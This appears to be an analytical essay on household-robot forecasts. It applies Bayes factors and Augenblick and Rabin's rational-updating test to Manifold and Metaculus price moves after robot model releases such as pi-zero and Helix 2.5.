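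Some people who sell learned robots agree with Brooks about humanoids. Kaan Dogrusoz runs Weave Robotics, whose laundry robot uses a Physical Intelligence VLA. Brooks quotes him from the Wall Street Journal in December 2025, calling humanoids the right idea with inadequate technology and comparing them to the Newton, Apple's failed hand-held computer. According to the Taiwanese summary, the Humanoids Summit that month had hardly any full-size humanoids, and most of the humanoids on show were Chinese robots about 122 cm tall. Physical Intelligence's robot made lattes with a 95 percent success rate, but Weave's robot had not finished folding a T-shirt after several minutes.

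The best-documented change of mind came from Holson, who worked at Brooks's company and cut his minimum wait for home robots from 15 years to six. Brooks also knew the Robot Olympics tasks well and had recommended them in his essay. In July 2026, at about the time of Holson's new estimate, Brooks wrote that a robot able to help elderly people was much further away than 2028.

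## Did the forecasts move in proportion to the evidence?

Holson and Brooks drew opposite conclusions from much the same robots. Judging whether a forecast moved too far or too little requires comparing the size of the move with the strength of the evidence. That comparison is easier when the forecast is a probability on a fixed question, as in Manifold's household-robot market, than when it is a date given in an interview.

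### The Bayes factors behind the price moves

Bayes' rule relates the odds before and after some new evidence $E$:

$$\frac{P(\text{YES}\mid E)}{P(\text{NO}\mid E)} = \frac{P(E\mid \text{YES})}{P(E\mid \text{NO})}\times\frac{P(\text{YES})}{P(\text{NO})}$$

The first fraction on the right is the Bayes factor, which measures how many times more likely the evidence was if a robot would meet the terms than if none would. A rise from 40 to 60 percent takes the odds from 0.67 to 1.5, a factor of 2.25. The fall from 67 to 49 percent during 2025 took the odds from 2.03 to 0.96, a factor of about 0.47.

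Unlike either figure, the last column below adjusts for the approaching deadline. It compares each closing price with what the price would have been at that point if the opening yearly rate had stayed the same.

| Price move | Period | Bayes factor | Allowing for the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 60% | August to late 2024 | 2.25 | About 2.5 |
| 50% to 60% | August to late 2024 | 1.5 | About 1.7 |
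| 67% to 49% | January to December 2025 | 0.47 | About 0.66 |
| 40% to 49% | August 2024 to December 2025 | 1.44 | About 2.1 |
| 50% to 49% | August 2024 to December 2025 | 0.96 | About 1.4 |

The table has two starting prices for August 2024 because the traders' comments conflict. One trader later recalled 40 percent, but another comment on Manifold, apparently from the weeks after Figure's August announcement, describes a "pretty constant 50%". The price may have dipped to 40 percent only briefly, so 50 percent is the better starting point.

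The release of $\pi_0$ in October 2024 could justify a rise from 50 to 60 percent. If a reliable household robot was coming by 2030, there might have been a 90 percent chance that somebody would show a robot emptying a dryer and folding the contents by the end of 2024. If not, the chance might still have been 55 percent, because laundry robots had been improving slowly for 14 years. The Bayes factor is then $0.90/0.55$, or about 1.6. These probabilities are guesses, but a factor of 2.5 would require the second one to be 36 percent, which seems too low for a demonstration in familiar surroundings. By mid-January the price had reached 67 percent without another major release, which is harder to justify.

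A falling price doesn't require bad news. Suppose that, with a YES on the way, there was a 40 percent chance that some company would document months of unattended housework by the end of 2025, and only a 10 percent chance otherwise. No company did. The Bayes factor for that silence is

$$\frac{1-0.40}{1-0.10} \approx 0.67$$

which is almost exactly the fall that remains after allowing for the deadline. However, the $\pi_{0.5}$ tests in unfamiliar homes also came out that year, and they were good news. If they deserved a factor of 1.5, the disappointments of 2025 would have needed a combined factor of about 0.44 to produce the same fall. It is difficult to find that much disappointment in the robot news alone.

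Over the 16 months, traders raised the odds in the robot's favour by a factor of between 1.4 and 2.1. This is a modest response to a period that included $\pi_0$, Helix, Gemini Robotics and $\pi_{0.5}$. Whether it was too modest depends on how many of the market's conditions those models affected.

### Which clauses the releases bore on

A robot must meet every clause of the Manifold terms, including several that attract little discussion. Laundry counts as a complete chore only if the robot sorts, washes, dries, folds, irons and puts away the clothes. Plant care includes pruning and repotting. The robot must also respond to non-verbal cues and recognise electrical hazards and fire risks.

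Figure published the most relevant new test, of its Helix 2.5 model, on 17 September 2026, after the last saved price. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, humanoids were tested on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes they had never entered, and they completed the whole task in 56 percent of trials. Figure gave no partial credit, so this measure is stricter than the scores for $\pi_{0.5}$. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* adds that all the homes were in the San Francisco Bay Area and that nobody had independently reviewed the figures.

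| Clause | Best evidence by late 2026 | Effect of the model releases |
|---|---|---|
| Works in a variety of homes | $\pi_{0.5}$ in three new homes, Helix 2.5 in 30 | Large |
| Handles several storeys, pets and fragile objects | Some dishes and glasses, no home test with stairs | Small |
| Does five of six complete chores | Parts of cleaning, laundry and dishwashing, fragments of cooking | Moderate |
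| Learns routines, follows instructions, responds to cues | Follows spoken instructions in new homes | Moderate for instructions, small for the rest |
| Matches most people's quality within five times their time | Fast enough on some chores, too slow on others | Moderate |
| Fails no more than 5% of the time | Met only on practised jobs, mostly with uniform items | Small |
| Recognises electrical and fire hazards | Not measured in Physical Intelligence's or Figure's home tests | Very small |
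| Has independent proof from real homes and satisfied users | Independent tests with low success, press trials with remote operators | Very small |

The releases had their largest effect on the clause about new homes. In 2023 a forecaster could reasonably have doubted that any learned robot would work in a stranger's bedroom, but by April 2025 that doubt was mostly gone. The releases also made it much more plausible that one model could learn many chores. But robots still fall far short of doing complete chores. Folding is one of six parts of laundry, and Rivière and Denain found no robot that had cleaned a whole kitchen from start to finish.

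A 56 percent success rate on three chores that Figure had chosen means that 44 percent of attempts failed, almost nine times the permitted failure rate. Towel-folding robots at a laundry business are well within the limit, passing 99 percent of their quality checks, but they handle only towels.

The newest models have had the least effect on the clause about independent proof. SUCCESS's *Home Robots Are Here* says that a Wall Street Journal reporter tried 1X's NEO and it did not complete a single task fully autonomously. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that in an early press trial NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher, with a human controlling every movement. 1X plans to block cooking on the first robots it delivers. *Home Robots Are Here* also mentions UniX AI's Panther, a humanoid that has appeared in footage from real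 homes making beds and frying eggs. UniX AI reportedly ships 100 of them a month. The evidence on this clause could change quickly if buyers start publishing careful accounts of what Panther does unaided.

### Treating breadth as reliability

Many arguments about household robots take evidence for the breadth clauses as evidence for all of the clauses. The error is easiest to see if $B$ stands for meeting the clauses about homes, chores and instructions, and $R$ for meeting those about failures, safety, speed and proof. A YES requires both:

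$$P(\text{YES}) = P(B)\times P(R\mid B)$$

Suppose a trader gives $B$ an 80 percent chance and $R$ a 50 percent chance if $B$ comes true, which makes the probability of a YES 40 percent. A new model then folds laundry in a house it has never entered, a result four times as likely if the breadth clauses will be met as if they won't. The odds on $B$ rise from 4:1 to 16:1, or from 80 to 94 percent. If the chance of $R$ given $B$ stays at 50 percent, the probability of a YES rises to 47 percent.

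A trader who conflates the two applies the factor of four to the odds of a YES, which raises them from 0.67 to 2.67, or a probability of 73 percent. The conflation error is to multiply the odds that all the clauses are met by a Bayes factor that applies to only some of them. In this example, even certainty about breadth could not raise the probability above 50 percent, because the reliability clause would still have only a 50 percent chance of being met.

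We can't tell from the price alone whether traders made this mistake. Someone who gave breadth a 60 percent chance and reliability a 67 percent chance would also have started at 40 percent, and could have risen to almost 67 percent on evidence of breadth alone. The comments on Manifold include both kinds of reasoning. For example, the trader most impressed by Figure 03 counted chores but also knew the robot did them imperfectly.

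Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake. A forecaster who concludes from Dyna's 24-hour napkin-folding run that household robots are nearly reliable enough is assuming that reliability at one narrow job extends to a wide range of jobs.

### When breadth does predict reliability

For VLAs, a demonstration of breadth is some evidence of reliability, contrary to the assumption in the example. The same network controls every chore, so training it to detect a slipping grip while clearing dishes may also make it drop fewer shirts. Varied training data also contain more odd situations and more recoveries from mistakes, so fewer things in a new home should be unfamiliar to the robot.

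Figure's test provides some of the best evidence that broad training improves success at specific chores. The company trained a comparison model on the same task-specific data but without pretraining on its large dataset of human behaviour, which covered far more than the three chores tested. The comparison model completed 9 percent of trials, against 56 percent for the full model. Toyota's blind comparison also supported this, and Rivière and Denain note that every leading company working on the hardest household tasks now starts from a pretrained model. They compare this with the moment in the last decade when adapting a pretrained language model began to beat training a new one for each task.

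In Figure's comparison, pretraining cut the failure rate roughly in half, from 91 to 44 percent. Reaching the 5 percent limit would take slightly more than three further halvings. If each comes from a similar increase in the amount and variety of data, robots could reach that limit this decade, but nobody has shown that the last halvings are as easy as the first.

Some failures do not depend on training. An early commenter on Manifold wrote that nobody had built a home device that had even two or three motorised joints in series and was as reliable as an ordinary appliance. The commenter argued that robots stop working because of dirty sensors, worn gripper surfaces and damaged cables. Airborne kitchen grease is a problem for a robot however many chores it has learned. Even software improvements don't always carry over from one task to another. Practice at pressing coffee did not help Physical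 Intelligence's robots fold boxes.

Breadth should therefore raise $P(R\mid B)$, though by less than it raises $P(B)$. In the earlier example, the probability of a YES would reach 60 percent if the new model also raised the chance of reliability from 50 to 64 percent. Helix 2.5's results on whole tasks in new homes might justify an increase of that size, but a video of a robot doing one chore in one kitchen would not.

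### Augenblick and Rabin's test of rational updating

The Bayes factors above depend on guesses about how likely each result was. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) presents a test that doesn't require such guesses. It is based on the principle that a rational person who changes their mind a lot should, on average, end up correspondingly more certain.

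They measure movement by adding up the squared changes in a probability $p$, and uncertainty by $p(1-p)$, which is highest at 50 percent (0.25) and zero at 0 or 100 percent. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. The proof takes one line of algebra for a single step from $p_t$ to $p_{t+1}$:

$$(p_{t+1}-p_t)^2 - \big[p_t(1-p_t) - p_{t+1}(1-p_{t+1})\big] = (2p_t-1)(p_t-p_{t+1})$$

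Rational forecasters cannot predict which way their forecasts will move next, because if they could, they would have moved them already. The expected value of $p_t-p_{t+1}$ is therefore zero, which makes the expected value of the right-hand side zero too.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate the result with two coin tosses. The chance of two heads starts at 25 percent. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to zero and the movement is $0.25^2$, or $1/16$. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 50 percent and then goes to 0 or 100 percent, for a total movement of $1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16$. The average movement is $3/16$, which equals the initial uncertainty of $0.25\times0.75$.

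The approximate Manifold prices were 50, 60, 67, 52, 53 and 49 percent. Their movement is

$$0.10^2+0.07^2+0.15^2+0.01^2+0.04^2 \approx 0.039$$

Traders changed their minds by a fair amount, but uncertainty about the outcome barely fell, from 0.25 at the start to 0.2499 at the end. The excess movement is 0.039, or 0.079 if the series starts at 40 percent. An excess means that prices tended to return towards 50 percent after moving away from it, as they would if traders overreacted and then corrected themselves.

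But these numbers are far too small to show that anyone was irrational. For a question that starts at 50 percent and runs until it resolves, Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster's movement exceeds 2.69 less than 5 percent of the time, and they think the true limit is close to 1.31. Reaching 1.31 would take about 33 swings of 20 percentage points. The market also hasn't resolved, so nobody can yet say whether the earlier swings were mistakes. A rational price near 49 percent still has about 0.25 of movement ahead of it on average.

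The surviving prices are also a biased sample. We know the 40 and 60 percent figures only because a trader commented on the jump between them, and a series built from moments that people remarked on will show too much movement. Random noise adds more. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) gives this effect as $2\sigma^2$ per step, where $\sigma$ is the typical error in each reading. Errors of 3 percentage points over five steps would add 0.009, nearly a quarter of the smaller excess. A useful test would pool many questions. Augenblick and Rabin suggest a minimum total movement of 3 for the main version of their test. Reaching that would take about a dozen finished questions that started near 50 percent.

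Underreaction is even harder to detect from a single series. If no robot arrives and the price slides evenly from 49 percent to zero over 48 months, its total movement will be only about 0.005. Such a series can still be rational, because the chance of a sudden jump to 100 percent balances the small monthly falls. The nearly flat Metaculus forecast for a robot cook, at 27 and then 26 percent, therefore doesn't prove that its forecasters ignored the evidence.

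To judge whether a forecast of a date moved too much, we need to know how uncertain the forecaster was. Augenblick and Rabin show that without this information, there is no limit on how much a rational person's expected value for a quantity can move. The Metaculus median for general AI went from 2030 to 2033 and back to 2030 within two years, but the medians alone can't show that this was irrational.

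### Overreaction to videos in late 2024

One explanation for the Manifold series is that traders were too impressed by humanoid videos in late 2024 and later corrected themselves. The clips they linked to in the comments did not show how often the robots failed.

Other forecasters have shown the same tendency. Augenblick and Rabin examined the predictions of more than 3,000 people on nearly 300 geopolitical events and found 20 percent more movement than rational updating would produce on average. People whose predictions moved too much on one event tended to do the same on others. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) found that people infer too much from weak evidence and too little from strong evidence. A promotional video is weak evidence about reliability, and a controlled trial in new homes is much stronger. That pattern would explain why the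 price rose in the months when the videos appeared and did not rise after $\pi_{0.5}$.

The timing does not perfectly fit the idea that videos easily sway traders, however. The late 2024 rise also coincided with $\pi_0$, which justified some response. On that account, the Figure 03 video of October 2025 should also have moved the price more than it did, though traders may have learned from the first episode. Large markets can also be more rational than the people trading in them. Augenblick and Rabin found movement and uncertainty reduction close to equal on Betfair, a sports betting exchange, once they removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise. But Betfair's users risk real money and soon learn the result.

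The correction was also partial, since the implied yearly rate was still higher in December 2025 than in August 2024. Overreaction can explain the peak in January but not the whole change.

### Underreaction to the robot results

The opposite explanation is that forecasters moved too little, as they repeatedly have with software. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, benchmark results in 2026 suggested that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The AI researchers surveyed in 2022 had also underestimated progress on many software milestones. Holson's surprise at the Robot Olympics results is a similar case in robotics.

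Some traders may not have heard of the most relevant result of 2025, Physical Intelligence's tests of robots in unfamiliar homes. Around the middle of that year, a commenter on Manifold dismissed laboratory demonstrations and wanted to see robots perform well in "arbitrary, unexpected, or adversarial environments". The tests were a step in that direction and had probably been published by then, but nobody in the surviving comments cited them in reply.

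The price of 49 percent is a strong argument against general underreaction. Reaching it from a starting probability of 10 percent takes a Bayes factor of about 8.6, and more if one accounts for the three years that had passed since early 2023. If RT-2, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$ had each doubled the odds, their combined factor would have been 8. But they were not independent evidence, because each used methods from earlier models, and they were mostly evidence about breadth. A combined factor of 4 seems more reasonable. It would raise a starting probability of 10 percent to 31 percent, close to what Metaculus forecasters implied in autumn 2025, and a starting probability of 20 percent to 50 percent.

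The record on software is also a doubtful guide to robots. Of the researchers' forecasts about physical tasks, only the one on laundry had reached its predicted date, and it was too early. The autumn 2026 tests don't suggest that traders had missed an imminent breakthrough either. A robot that fails 44 percent of the time at three chores would have to improve a lot in the three years before the deadline.

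### Following general AI timelines

The third explanation is that most of the movement had little to do with robots. The similar falls in the yearly rates for household robots and general AI during 2025 support this, as do the more optimistic forecasts for both in 2026. At least one trader also expected the two to go together. In an old Manifold comment, the trader called software the only bottleneck and was surprised that the household robot market was so far below the site's optimistic AI forecasts.

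A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. At a constant yearly chance, the Metaculus medians imply that the probability of general AI before 2030 fell from about 48 to 32 percent between February 2025 and February 2026. Suppose traders thought a household robot had a 90 percent chance of meeting the terms if general AI arrived in time, and 45 percent if it did not. Their price would have gone from

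$$0.48\times0.90+0.52\times0.45 \approx 0.67$$

to

$$0.32\times0.90+0.68\times0.45 \approx 0.59$$

Even with a strong link between the two, AI timelines account for about 8 of the 18 points the price lost in 2025. Part of those 8 is due to the passage of time, since general AI also had one less year to arrive. The other 10 points must have another cause, such as the correction of an earlier overreaction.

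It is reasonable for robot forecasts to depend partly on progress in general AI, because general-purpose models are already used in robot systems. According to Rivière and Denain, Figure uses an OpenAI model to help its robots track their progress through a task. In tests by the AI company Anthropic, newer general models were better at recognising when a movement proposed by a VLA would fail. Their supervision still made the VLA slightly worse on average, but the strongest models helped with tasks the VLA could not do alone. Faster progress in general AI should therefore speed up the development of household robots, at least in planning and error detection, but it will not stop hardware such as cables from wearing out.

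The dates only weakly support this explanation. Traders in the household market lost nearly all of their confidence before 12 July 2025, while the two Metaculus readings for general AI are a year apart, so they don't show when in that year the forecast changed. In 2026 robot forecasters also had robotics news to consider, including $\pi_{0.7}$ and much cheaper humanoids.

The price changes are best explained by an overreaction in late 2024, followed by a correction that longer AI timelines made larger. Some traders probably also missed or undervalued the $\pi_{0.5}$ tests, which would have supported the price in spring 2025. Daily prices from the weeks around 22 April 2025 could help settle this. A jump that soon faded would suggest that traders noticed the tests and then lost interest, while no change would suggest that they had expected the result or had never heard of it.
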